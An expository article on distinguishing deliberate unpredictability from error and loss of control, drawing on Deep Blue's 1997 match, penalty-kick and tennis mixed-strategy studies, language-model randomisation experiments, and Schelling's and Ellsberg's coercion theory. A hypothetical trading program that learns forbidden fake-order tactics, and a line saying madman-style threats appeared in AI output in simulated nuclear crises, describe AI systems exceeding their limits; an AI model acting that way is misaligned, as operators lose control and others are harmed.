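# Telling deliberate unpredictability from miscalibration in autonomous agents

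## Two causes of unpredictable behaviour

An autonomous agent is a person, state or machine that chooses its actions without anyone approving each one. Such an agent may be hard to predict because unpredictability benefits it, as when a poker player varies her bets or a government keeps an enemy unsure how it would respond to an attack. It may also be hard to predict because it has misjudged its situation, or because whoever should be controlling it no longer can. Deliberate and mistaken behaviour can look the same to an outside observer.

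A rival who mistakes an error for a threat may retaliate against someone who wanted no conflict. A negotiating partner who mistakes it for a tactic may refuse to compromise when correcting the facts would have settled the matter. An overseer, such as an AI developer or a regulator, needs to know whether to change a system's goals or repair a fault, because repairing a fault does not correct a bad goal.

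### Deep Blue's 44th move

A much-retold example comes from chess. On 3 May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, began a six-game match in New York against Deep Blue, an IBM computer that could examine about 200 million positions a second. By move 44 of the first game Kasparov was clearly winning. Deep Blue could have prolonged the game by giving check with a rook. Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, reprints an analysis by the grandmaster John Nunn that follows the check to move 60. Deep Blue instead moved the rook to a square where it did nothing to stop Kasparov's pawns. He pushed one to within a step of becoming a queen, and the IBM team resigned.

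The machine's builders blame a bug. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, told the radio producer Stephanie Foo in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014) that the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but at the last second switched to a completely different one. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the main developer, wrote in his memoir *Behind Deep Blue* (2002) that the bug involved how the program handled its thinking time. It had troubled the team for over a month and had already made a sister machine, Deep Blue Jr, give away a pawn in a training game. A colleague of Hsu's fixed it on the night after game 1. In the online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt doubted that any such bug existed, but conceded the point when another participant quoted passages from Hsu's memoir.

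The evidence that Kasparov read the move as deep planning is weaker. According to a Slashdot review of Hsu's memoir, Kasparov's team spent all night studying the move and concluded that the computer had foreseen a very distant checkmate in the line it avoided. The statistician Nate Silver treated Kasparov's interpretation as the turning point of the match in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Andy Boyd of the University of Houston quotes Silver's claim that Kasparov took the odd play for "a sign of superior intelligence", and according to Silver, Kasparov's confidence never recovered.

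Kasparov denies it, and his aide told Foo that he called the idea ridiculous. Kasparov writes in his own book on the match that he dismissed the move as the sort of inexplicable thing computers do in lost positions, according to Collins's summary in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (2017). Campbell offered his view of the psychological damage only as a theory and said he did not know whether it was true. Hyatt accepted that there was a bug but still called the psychological part idle speculation. Kasparov has an obvious interest in denying it, but he freely admits that game 2 wrecked his composure, which he would be unlikely to do if he were protecting his pride. So there probably was a bug, the sleepless night is plausible hearsay, and there is very little evidence that this one move cost Kasparov the match.

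Retellings have also confused two different moves. TIME connects the glitch with the move that upset Kasparov in game 2, and says the machine had too many options and chose among them at random. Choosing at random would be a built-in rule, whereas Hsu describes a fault. The chess writer Albert Silver (2015) treats the games separately in *Deep Blue's cheating move*. In game 2 Deep Blue declined pawns that Kasparov had left as bait and played a quiet, strong sequence, and Kasparov suspected that a human grandmaster had stepped in. The machine's log, which Hyatt posted, points to ordinary calculation. The program ranked the greedy-looking queen move highest until the eleventh level of its search, where that move's score dropped from 55 to 32 and a bishop move scored 37. Kasparov told Peter Doggers, in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, that IBM had never really explained the choice.

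Someone on the IBM side seems to have made Deep Blue deliberately unpredictable in this match, through the timing of its moves rather than the moves themselves. Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who worked for IBM, later said that the team programmed Deep Blue to take much longer than usual over some moves. Broekhuyse (2017), in *Garry Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, quotes him as saying that this way "the machine becomes unpredictable, which was our main goal". Hannah Fry, in *How Did A Computer Beat A Chess Grandmaster?*, adds that the machine sometimes waited several minutes after finishing its calculation, so that it looked less certain than it was. The stated motive rests on Illescas's word, and Doggers reports that he later deferred to a colleague on another of his recollections. If he is right about the delays, Kasparov faced a planned surprise and an accidental one from the same opponent within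 days, without being told which was which.

### Unpredictability, intent and error

Unpredictability depends on an observer's forecast, meaning the probabilities the observer assigns to the agent's possible actions. The observer is whoever must infer the cause of the behaviour, such as a rival, negotiating partner, developer or regulator. The agent is unpredictable to that observer when the forecast stays spread over many actions, or when the agent keeps taking actions the observer thought unlikely.

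The same act can therefore surprise one observer and not another. IBM's team had known about the bug for a month, so a senseless move was a familiar nuisance to them. Kasparov had asked for Deep Blue's earlier games but, as Broekhuyse recounts, did not get them, so he could not have known about the pawn in the training game. Even calling the move "random" may be an overstatement. A timing fault can produce a move unrelated to the position without any randomness in the program, and someone with the code and the exact clock readings might have been able to predict the move.

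Deliberate unpredictability is behaviour that an agent makes hard to forecast because doing so serves its aims. In game theory, a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. Deliberate unpredictability raises the agent's expected payoff by keeping the observer uncertain, so the benefit would vanish if the observer could foresee every action. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In some contests, every equilibrium requires a mixed strategy, a rule that picks among actions with set probabilities, because a rival would exploit any fixed habit.

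The word "because" matters in that definition, since much purposeful behaviour surprises people as a by-product. Deep Blue found its bishop move in game 2 by searching for strong moves, and the move would have been just as strong against an opponent who expected it. A better player, or one with private information, will often surprise a weaker one without trying to.

Miscalibration is a mismatch between an agent's estimates or confidence and the facts that causes its actions to miss their goal. The clearest case in the match is Kasparov's resignation of game 2 in a position he could probably have drawn. He told Doggers that he would have played the saving queen move against a human, but he wrongly assumed that the machine could not have overlooked it. He wanted the best result available, but lost half a point because he trusted his opponent's accuracy too much.

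Loss of control means that events no longer follow from the choices of whoever is supposed to be in charge. The rook move in game 1 was a loss of control rather than miscalibration, at least on Hsu's account, because the program's calculation had selected the check but the program played a different move. Observers tend to class both conditions as "error" because both produce surprises that nobody intended, but they need different remedies. Better information would have saved Kasparov in game 2, but it would not have helped Deep Blue on move 44 of game 1, where the estimate was fine but the program did not act on it.

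### Agent and operator

The question of intent comes up once for a human chess player but twice for an autonomous agent, because the agent's operator may or may not intend what the agent does. The operator is the person, company or state that deploys the agent. IBM was Deep Blue's operator. A government is the operator of a missile battery and, in a looser sense, of the officer who commands it.

A machine can have an aim without having feelings or a plan in the human sense. An action serves a machine's aim if the search or training behind it selected the action for its effect. By that standard, Deep Blue aimed to reach good positions but not to unsettle anyone, because its search didn't evaluate moves by their effect on Kasparov's nerves. The delays served IBM's purposes, not the machine's. The table compares the chess cases with two invented ones.

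| Behaviour | Agent | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's long pauses | Follows a timing rule; its search gives no weight to the effect on Kasparov | Wants Kasparov unsettled, on Illescas's account |
| Deep Blue's rook move in game 1 | Its calculation had chosen another move | Wants the longest possible resistance |
| A bargaining program bluffs, as its owner instructed | Selects the bluff for its effect | Intends the bluff |
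| An officer opens fire without orders, to frighten the enemy | Acts on purpose | Has lost control of the officer |

The officer's case is easy to misjudge because the officer fired deliberately but the government did not intend the shooting. A rival with excellent evidence that the officer took aim, waited and fired would still know very little about the government's intentions. The same could be true of a machine. If a company's trading program learned to confuse competitors with fake orders that the company had forbidden, the program's behaviour would be strategic, but the company would have lost control of it. An investigator who found only the strategy would blame the wrong party, and one who found only that the company knew nothing might wrongly conclude that the program had merely malfunctioned.

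### Mixed cases

Both causes can also operate in a single agent, because a deliberate plan can rest on false beliefs. In game 6, the last of the match, Kasparov made a pawn move on his seventh turn that allowed a well-known knight sacrifice. Deep Blue played the sacrifice at once, and Kasparov was soon in a lost position. By his own explanation, as Broekhuyse reports it, he had gambled that Deep Blue would not give up the knight, because computers of that period rarely gave up pieces for long-term chances. He was right about computers in general, but IBM's programmers had put the sacrifice into Deep Blue's opening book, a stored list of moves to play without calculation. If that explanation is right, Kasparov chose the pawn move deliberately, but his prediction of Deep Blue's reply was badly miscalibrated.

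Not everyone accepts this reading. It looked to Hyatt as if Kasparov had simply played two familiar moves in the wrong order by mistake. The Slashdot reviewer considers a deliberate gamble quite possible, and Broekhuyse finds both explanations unlikely. When Doggers raised it with him, Kasparov said that he did not know why he had done it, then immediately added that he had believed the machine would never take. Decades later, it is still unclear whether he planned it or slipped, even though he is alive, highly articulate and willing to talk.

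An accident can also become a tactic. Suppose a government's aircraft strays over a border through a navigation error, and the government, seeing that its neighbour is alarmed, lets people believe it sent the plane on purpose. The silence is deliberate even though the flight was an error, so the answer to "was it intentional?" changes over time. Kasparov voiced a similar suspicion when Doggers reminded him that Hsu had attributed another of Deep Blue's mistakes to a bug. He replied that all these bugs somehow worked in IBM's favour. Doggers pointed out that this one had given Kasparov a chance to draw. Even when an accident does help someone, the benefit alone is weak evidence of design, since some accidents are bound to be lucky.

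### Weighing the evidence

Since an observer can rarely settle the cause outright, it helps to have a rule for how far a piece of evidence should move a judgement. Bayes' rule supplies one, and it is easiest to use with odds. The prior odds are the odds of one explanation against another before the new evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. The rule is a multiplication:

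odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that an agent's strange conduct is intentional, which is a probability of 20%. The observer then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the conduct is intentional as if it is an error. This triples the odds to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/(3 + 4), or about 43%.

Counting cases shows why the probability of intent stays below one half. If 20 of 100 such incidents are intentional and 80 are erroneous, evidence that appears in 60% of the intentional incidents and 20% of the erroneous ones will appear in 12 and 16 incidents respectively. This evidence favours intent three to one and raises its probability from 20% to about 43%, but error remains more likely. From this starting point, only a likelihood ratio above 4 would make intent more likely than error. A second piece of evidence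 of the same strength would raise the odds of intent to 9 to 4, or 69%, but only if the two pieces are independent given the cause, so two newspapers repeating the same rumour would count as one piece of evidence.

A strange act favours one explanation over another only if that explanation makes the act more probable. Deep Blue's rook move was bizarre, but a machine that saw defeat in every line might have played it, and so might a machine with a bug. If the two probabilities are about equal, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the observer's beliefs should barely change. Kasparov says he had long experience of computers playing nonsense in lost positions, and given that prior he was right to read little into the move. His helpers, if the story of their night is true, gave more weight to the machine's hidden strength. IBM's team had the bug on its list. With these different priors, all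 three could have applied Bayes' rule correctly and still disagreed about the move.

The 43% figure holds only if intent and error are the only possible explanations, because odds compare two hypotheses and leave out any third. In game 2, Kasparov mainly suspected that a human grandmaster was feeding moves to the machine. Knowing the odds of strategy against malfunction would not have helped him judge how seriously to take that suspicion, however much evidence he had for those odds.

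## How deliberate randomisation works and what pattern it leaves

An observer needs to know what deliberate unpredictability looks like to judge how strongly a surprising act suggests intent rather than error. Game theory predicts this exactly for mixed strategies, and researchers have tested the predictions against thousands of penalty kicks and tennis serves.

### The penalty kick

A well-struck penalty reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, too fast for a goalkeeper to see where the ball is going and then get there, so kicker and goalkeeper have to pick a side at practically the same moment. For *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Italy, Spain and England. Right-footed players find it easier to shoot to the goalkeeper's right and left-footed players to the goalkeeper's left, so he sorted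 the kicks by the kicker's natural and weaker side. His equations label the weaker side "left" for everyone. The table gives the percentage of kicks that scored.

| | Goalkeeper dives to weaker side | Goalkeeper dives to natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to weaker side | 58.30 | 94.97 |
| Kicker shoots to natural side | 92.91 | 69.92 |

If a kicker always shot to his natural side, a goalkeeper who noticed would dive there every time, and the kicker would score only 69.9% of his penalties. He would do better by tossing a fair coin to choose a side, but the goalkeeper could still exploit this. The goalkeeper's best reply would be to dive to the kicker's weaker side every time, which would hold the kicker to 75.6%.

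The kicker does best with a mix that leaves the goalkeeper nothing to exploit. Let k be the probability that he shoots to his weaker side. His scoring rate depends on the dive as follows:

dive to the weaker side: 58.30k + 92.91(1 − k)

dive to the natural side: 94.97k + 69.92(1 − k)

The two rates are equal when 59.66k = 22.99, so k is 38.5%. At that mix the kicker scores 79.6% of the time whichever way the goalkeeper dives. Similarly, if the goalkeeper dives to the weaker side with probability g, the kicker's two options are equally good when 59.66g = 25.05, so g is 42.0%. Together, the two mixes form an equilibrium. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss has such an equilibrium. His result, the minimax theorem, gives Palacios-Huerta's paper its title.

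The professionals came very close. Kickers chose the weaker side 40.0% of the time and goalkeepers 42.3%. Individuals varied a lot around these averages. Roberto Baggio shot to his weaker side in 55% of his recorded penalties and Gabriel Batistuta in 19%. Both could still have been right, since their own scoring chances probably differed from the average, but there are too few recorded penalties to fill in a separate table for each player.

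### Three marks of an equilibrium mix

An observer who sees only choices and outcomes can check whether every action in the mix does equally well on average. If a penalty kicker scored more often on one side, he should shoot there more often and would no longer be willing to mix. The goalkeeper keeps the kicker's two scoring rates equal by diving in the right proportions, so unequal rates may reflect the goalkeeper's mistake rather than the kicker's.

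Another sign of deliberate randomisation is that each choice is independent of past ones, as long as the payoffs stay the same. Palacios-Huerta notes that professional footballers keep written records of their opponents' penalties. A goalkeeper who had studied these records could predict the shots of a kicker who tended to change sides each time, even if the kicker's overall split were exactly 38.5 to 61.5.

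The least intuitive mark is that the opponent's payoffs determine a player's mix. This is hard to see in the penalty kick, because any change in a scoring rate changes both players' payoffs. It is easier to see in a game that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt studied in 2001, and that Foster (2026) used to test AI systems in *Do Language Models Mix?* One player, Row, picks Top or Bottom while the other, Column, picks Left or Right. Row wants to match (Top with Left, Bottom with Right) and Column wants to mismatch. Column gets 2 for a mismatch and 1 for a match. Row gets 1 for a mismatch, 2 for matching on Bottom and Right, and a prize of k for matching on Top and Left.

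If Row plays Top with probability p, Column gets p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right. These are equal when p is one half, whatever the value of k. Raising Row's own prize from 2 to 8 should therefore leave Row's behaviour unchanged. Column's behaviour should change, because Column now has to play Left only 1/k of the time to keep Row indifferent. Most people's instinct, however, is to treat a bigger prize for Top as a reason to play Top.

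Even a skilled strategist will not show these marks against a weak opponent. If a goalkeeper dives each way half the time, shots to the kicker's natural side score 81.4% of the time and shots to his weaker side 76.6%, so he should shoot to his natural side every time until the goalkeeper adjusts. The absence of an equilibrium mix therefore does not show that an agent lacks a strategy.

### Announcing the odds and hiding the draw

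The kicker who chooses one side 38.5% of the time loses nothing if the goalkeeper knows that figure, as long as he hides which side he will choose next. Security patrols can also reveal their odds while keeping each choice secret, and a defender may even want to publish the odds.

Suppose one patrol has to cover two gates. An attacker gains 3 by getting through gate A, gains 1 by getting through gate B, and loses 2 if the patrol is at the gate it attacks. Each day the patrol picks a gate at random, choosing A with probability p. The attacker's expected gain is 3(1 − p) − 2p from attacking A and p − 2(1 − p) from attacking B. At p = 5/8, both equal −1/8, so an attacker who knows the odds does best not to attack. The same is true for any p between 3/5 and 2/3.

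An attacker who wrongly believed that the patrol always stood at A would attack B, so the defender gains from announcing that it randomises, if people believe it. A fixed rota that put the patrol at A on five days out of eight would be much worse, because an attacker who had learned it would go to A on one of the other three days and collect 3. Random tax audits, which Foster gives as an example of useful randomisation, can deter evasion in a similar way. Taxpayers may know the audit rate without knowing whose returns the office will pick.

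This openness makes it much easier to establish why a defender is unpredictable. A defender that chooses its patrols with a randomising device can show an inspector the rule and the past draws without revealing tomorrow's. If patrols vary because of bad radios or confused orders, the defender has no such rule to show, although it could invent one afterwards.

### Private reasons behind a mix

Few kickers think in percentages. A player asked why he went left will probably say that the goalkeeper was leaning or that his ankle felt stiff. In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi showed that such reasons are compatible with a mixed equilibrium.

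Suppose that before each penalty the kicker has a slight private reason to prefer one side, and that the goalkeeper knows how such reasons vary but cannot see the current one. The goalkeeper's mix makes the two sides almost equally good for the kicker, so even a tiny reason settles the choice. Put the reasons on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely and higher values favouring the weaker side. A kicker who shoots to the weaker side whenever the value is above 0.615 will do so 38.5% of the time. He always has a reason for his choice, but the goalkeeper cannot tell him from someone who randomises. Harsanyi proved that in almost all games, as the private differences shrink, the resulting frequencies approach those of the mixed equilibrium. Economists call this purification because it explains a mixed strategy as the result of pure, or non-random, choices.

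A player may sincerely explain every single act and still be playing an equilibrium mix. The full statistical pattern does not prove that he meant to be unpredictable either, since years of punishment for bad habits could have taught it to him. Mark Walker and John Wooders, who studied tennis serves, allow that players may recognise the correct mix only subconsciously.

### What professionals do

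Their study, *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), used videotapes of ten top-level men's matches with 3,026 first serves. A server has to vary between the receiver's left and right for the same reason that a kicker does. Walker and Wooders separated the serves by server and by side of the court, which gave them 40 sets of data, and tested whether serves to the left and right were equally likely to win the point. At the 5% significance level, chance alone should produce about two rejections in 40 tests, and they got one. Palacios-Huerta ran the same kind of test on the 42 players in his data who were involved in at least 30 penalties. The test rejected equal success for three of them, where chance would give 2.1.

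The evidence on independence is more mixed. Both studies counted runs, which are unbroken strings of the same choice. Too many runs mean that a player changes sides too often, and too few mean that he repeats himself too often. Two of the 42 footballers failed the test. One was Alan Shearer, who produced 21 runs in 31 penalties when about 15 would be expected. This is weak evidence of a habit, because with 42 players tested, at least one was likely to have a record like this by chance. In tennis, five of the 40 sets failed, and a joint test on all 40 rejected independence with a p-value of 0.001, mainly because servers switched direction too often.

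In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose studied 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues. Most of the kickers appeared only a few times, so the three economists worked out which predictions still hold when data from different players are pooled. One is that kickers should shoot down the middle more often than goalkeepers stay there, and the data showed this. (In Palacios-Huerta's data, kickers shot down the middle 7.5% of the time and goalkeepers stayed there 1.7% of the time.) Among the 27 kickers with at least five penalties, tests at the 10% level rejected equal success rates across directions for five, compared with 2.7 expected by chance. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) summarise the study in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* and consider it weak evidence against the theory.

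Gauriot and colleagues also address an old complaint that these samples were too small to detect departures from equilibrium. They used nearly 500,000 serves from over 3,000 matches, recorded by the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system. Men's win rates still fitted equilibrium. Women's fitted less well, but only because of matches in which the receiver ranked in the lower half; against higher-ranked receivers, the server's win rates were close to equal. They suggest that receivers who mix badly lose more against a fast serve, which gives men more reason to learn to mix well. Both men's and women's serves depended somewhat on their past serves, women's more than men's, and higher-ranked men's less than lower-ranked men's. An earlier, smaller tennis study by Hsu, Huang and Tang had found independence, and *Randomization and serial dependence in professional tennis matches* (Spiliopoulos, 2018) describes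 the disagreement as long-standing. The size of Gauriot and colleagues' sample makes a strong case that even experts' serves are slightly predictable from their past ones.

Pooling can also make equilibrium play look like a deviation. Sentana (2025), in *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, had junior footballers take repeated penalties against the same goalkeepers, which hardly ever happens in real matches, and got results consistent with equilibrium. In *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, treating different opponents as one produced false rejections of equilibrium, because a player who rightly adjusts his mix to each goalkeeper looks inconsistent in the combined record.

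### What people do in the laboratory

Ordinary people playing unfamiliar games do much worse. In an experiment by Barry O'Neill, 25 pairs of people played a four-card game 105 times for a nickel a round. In equilibrium, each player chooses the joker 40% of the time. Walker and Wooders applied their tennis tests to O'Neill's data and rejected equal success for 10 of the 50 players and independence for 15, 13 of whom had switched too often.

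Psychologists have for decades found the same tendency in people asked to produce random sequences. People avoid repeating themselves because a long streak does not look random to them, although truly random sequences contain plenty of streaks. But Palacios-Huerta cites an experiment in which some people learned to choose randomly after several hours of training.

It is less clear that skill at one game carries over to another. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) reported in their paper *Experientia Docet* that professional footballers brought their ability to mix strategies into abstract laboratory games. Gauriot and colleagues report that another team could not replicate the result, and that Wooders argued the original data did not fit equilibrium.

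When the agent is a person, then, too much switching should count very little against deliberate randomisation, because people typically switch too much when they try to be random. This is no reason to expect the same of a machine, which might use a proper random number generator or have quite different habits.

### Whether language models can randomise

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found that language models are bad at choosing at random with set probabilities, even though they write by drawing each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. They asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and repeated each request 100 times. The models almost always gave whichever answer was meant to be more likely. When asked for "1" 49% of the time, they answered "0" nearly every time. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's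 word choices more varied, made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model they tried it on.

Foster's newer experiment covers six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and separates choosing the right mix from carrying it out. In the Top-and-Bottom game, where Row should play Top half the time whatever the prize, all six models played Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies once the prize multiplier reached 8. Goeree and Holt's human subjects had done so 96% of the time. Foster read a sample of replies, and in every one from Gemma 4, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. In one reply, it noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

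With the multiplier at 2, Gemma 4 played Top at the equilibrium rate of exactly half, but only because in all 1,440 replies it picked whichever action the prompt listed first, and Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts. Anyone who knew the order could have predicted every choice. Higher temperature can also make choices look like equilibrium play, since it pushes them towards 50:50 whether or not that is the right mix. A game with an uneven equilibrium is therefore better for telling strategy from noise.

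The models also failed to randomise when they could see their own past choices. Foster gave them ten decisions in a row with instructions to mix equally, and five of the six models switched actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each action, whereas a fair coin would do that in about 12. People also switch too often, but far less than these models did, and the cause may be different.

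A random number tool largely fixed the models' errors in carrying out a mix. When Foster stated the probabilities and offered the tool, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. Models also have to recognise when to randomise, and *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Lingyu Yang, 2025) had already proposed studying that decision on its own by giving models ready-made random choices. In Foster's game, Haiku used the tool in nearly every decision, but Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions at the higher prizes. An opponent who had learned the models' habits could still have earned about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models, while the gain against Haiku and Luna was indistinguishable from zero.

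These are one-shot games with imaginary money, and Foster did not test the largest commercial models. Still, an observer who sees a language model's choices vary should not assume it is playing a mixed strategy. A call to a random number generator just before the choice would be much better evidence, especially if the model then followed the draw.

### How many observations it takes

Suppose an observer wants to know whether an agent mixes 50:50 or 60:40. The usual standards are a two-sided test at the 5% level, which wrongly rejects a true 50:50 mix one time in twenty, and 80% power, which means that the test detects a true 60:40 mix four times in five. The number of observations needed is approximately

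n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]²

which comes to about 194. The 0.1 is the difference between the two mixes, and because the formula squares it, smaller differences get expensive quickly. Telling 50:50 from 55:45 takes about 783 observations, while 50:50 against 70:30 takes only 47.

Most of Palacios-Huerta's players were involved in no more than 15 to 20 penalties a season, so 194 penalties would take at least ten seasons, during which the player would age and his opponents would change. Checking for equal success takes even more data. By the same standards, an observer would need about 250 kicks to each side to distinguish a scoring rate of 75% on one side from 85% on the other. Foster could ask a model the same question 1,440 times. A government watching a rival through its third crisis in twenty years has only three observations, each made under different circumstances,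 and cannot use a statistical test to determine whether the rival is mixing.

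## Threats left to chance and feigned madness

A penalty kicker gains by hiding what he will do, but a government's threat of nuclear war can fail because its rival can easily predict that it won't carry it out. Ellsberg (1968) modeled this problem as a game in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in March 1959. The victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept the result or punish. Punishment usually hurts the threatener too, so a sensible threatener would rather accept resistance than punish it, and the victim resists because he knows this.

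A threatener can get around the problem by creating a danger that could cause harm without anyone deciding to, by pretending to be someone who would punish whatever the consequences, or by actually giving up the power to hold back. All three can look like loss of control to an observer.

### Rocking the boat

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described two people in a rowing boat. If one says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe him. If he rocks the boat so that it might tip, the other has good reason to row, because the rocker never has to choose to drown. Schelling (1980) called this a threat that leaves something to chance, since an accident, a third party or somebody's panic may settle the outcome.

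Even a small risk can be enough. Suppose the target of a threat would lose 1,000 in a disaster and the prize in dispute is worth 10 to it. If the disaster happens with probability p, refusing to yield costs the target p × 1,000 on average, and yielding costs it 10. It should therefore yield when

p × 1,000 > 10, or p > 1%

The threatener runs the same risk. If it would also lose 1,000 but values the prize at 20, it can accept a risk of up to 2%. Any risk between 1% and 2% is then enough to make the target give in and still acceptable to the threatener.

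The risk usually builds up over time. Schelling imagined a threat that exposes both sides to a 1% risk of disaster each week until the target complies, which adds up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, over ten weeks. The target's best choice depends on how long it expects the pressure to last. At 0.5% a week, its expected loss is 5 if it holds out for one week and about 15 if it holds out for three. It should resist an opponent who will back down within a week and yield at once to one who will keep going for three. Shared risk makes the threat more believable, but the target still has to judge the threatener's resolve.

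Schelling insisted that the danger has to be real, because a government can't raise the risk of war from 2% to 7% by announcing it. It has to do something that leaves everyone a little less sure that the conflict can be kept under control. His examples include breaking accepted limits, introducing new weapons, bringing in headstrong allies and showing "irresponsibility". An observer would expect much the same behaviour from a government that was losing control.

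The danger can also arise without anyone intending a threat. In a crisis, both sides put their forces on alert for good defensive reasons, and the alerts make a false alarm more likely to start a war. A peaceful ending is only weak evidence of how dangerous the crisis was. If an observer initially considers a 1% risk of war and no risk equally likely, a peaceful ending lowers the probability of the 1% risk only from 50% to 49.7%.

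### Acting mad

Ellsberg gave a second lecture that month, "The Political Uses of Madness", about a blackmailer who gets his way by being "convincingly mad". According to a chronology from the American Mathematical Society, he gave six public lectures on coercion in Boston and repeated two of them in a Harvard seminar. Henry Kissinger, later Richard Nixon's national security adviser, ran the seminar.

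The political scientist Roseanne McManus, in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, distinguishes two kinds of madness in the lecture. One is unpredictability, the belief that the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything". In the example above, 1% is the probability at which the target does equally well by yielding or resisting. The other is having unusual payoffs, such as complete indifference to the costs of war. A blackmailer with unusual payoffs may be entirely consistent, and easy to predict for anyone who knows what he wants.

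A threatener who rocks the boat can admit to being sane, because the boat might tip anyway. In History News Network's version of this idea, two people are chained together at the edge of a cliff, and one of them dances closer and closer to the drop. He doesn't have to convince the other that he would jump. Someone who feigns madness may run no risk at all, but his threat fails if the target realizes he is sane.

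Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the lecture as a warning about America's adversaries, not advice to American leaders. He also doubted that it had influenced Nixon. The idea has since spread well beyond strategists and has appeared in AI models' output during simulated nuclear crises.

### Giving up control for real

Schelling's purest example of a threat left to chance is a little black box containing a roulette wheel and a device that will start a total war if a certain number comes up. The wheel spins once a day. The box's owner shows the enemy how it works, states his demands, and proves that he can't stop it until the enemy meets them. Automated retaliation is the closest real counterpart, although a government that lets an ally or a local commander decide also gives up some control.

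Schelling thought that the box might be safer if it were fully automatic, because the enemy would gain nothing by waiting for its owner to lose his nerve. But the daily risk has to be small. If the chance of war were 1% each day and the enemy agreed immediately but needed ten days to withdraw, the total chance of war would still be 9.6%.

To illustrate such a small-probability threat, he imagined a European country that wants Soviet troops out of Hungary. Moscow ignores an outright threat of terrible damage because carrying it out would be suicidal for the country. So the country sends one missile a day over the Soviet Union, each with a nuclear warhead and a random device that may set it off. Chance determines whether each missile explodes, but the government, unlike the owner of the box, decides every morning whether to send another, so it is still rocking the boat.

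| Device | What the threatener still controls | Is the danger real? | Can the threatener explain it openly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocking the boat | Whether to go on, but not whether the boat tips | Yes | Yes |
| Feigned madness | Its own actions | Not necessarily | No, because the target must believe the act |
| A box that nobody can stop | Nothing, once the box is running | Yes | It has to, or the target won't know what to do |

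The owner of the box is a deliberate strategist on the day he switches it on and has lost control from then on.

### Why calculating players imitate uncontrolled ones

Pretending to be uncontrolled works only if some people really are, or if observers think so. Economists worked out the logic using the example of a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the market, so the chain would not fight the last rival, because there would be no one left to deter. The second-to-last rival can foresee this and so has no reason to fear a price war either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier rival. Reinhard Selten, who published the puzzle in 1978, found the conclusion logically sound but hard to believe.

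In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a small doubt changes the result. If rivals think there is a slight chance that the chain's owner fights every time, regardless of cost, a calculating owner can profit by fighting early on, because rivals cannot tell the two kinds of owner apart.

By the same reasoning, an observer may learn little from one escalation. Suppose that 5 of every 100 leaders are uncontrolled and always escalate, and that the other 95 are calculating. If the calculating leaders always imitate them, all 100 escalate and the probability that an escalating leader is uncontrolled stays at 5%. If calculating leaders escalate only one time in ten, 5 uncontrolled leaders and an average of 9.5 calculating ones escalate, and the probability rises to 5/14.5, or about 34%. A second escalation would raise it to 84% if calculating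 leaders decide independently each time.

An observer rarely knows how common imitation is, and the rate won't stay fixed anyway. Rare imitation is persuasive, which makes it tempting, and the more leaders give in to the temptation the less persuasive it becomes. Kreps and Wilson calculated where this settles. Take ten towns, a 5% chance that the owner always fights, and rivals who enter if they think the chance of a price war is below one half. In equilibrium the first six rivals stay away without the chain fighting anyone. The seventh enters, because a calculating owner no longer has enough future business to protect. Such an owner fights the seventh rival with probability 0.37, and if he does, the remaining rivals raise their estimate that he always fights to

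0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.37) = 12.5%

The calculating owner uses a mixed strategy to decide when to look uncontrolled. If he backs down even once, his rivals know he is calculating. That inference is much weaker outside the model, because a genuinely impulsive person may also back down sometimes.

Applying the result to governments takes some care, because the chain faces a series of similar rivals who have all seen its record, whereas a government faces a few crises with different stakes. Avidit Acharya and Edoardo Grillo modeled bargaining before a war, with a crazy leader who makes unreasonable offers and always picks the most aggressive option. McManus reports their finding that a rational leader can sometimes get a better deal by pretending to be crazy, but she considers their definition of craziness too narrow to support many conclusions about real leaders.

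### The nuclear alert of October 1969

Richard Nixon gave the strategy its name, if his chief of staff H. R. Haldeman remembered correctly. By Haldeman's account, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he might do anything to end the war, and planned to have his staff spread the word that "We can't restrain him when he is angry". Nixon denied that the conversation took place, as Drezner notes in *Does the Madman Theory Actually Work?*

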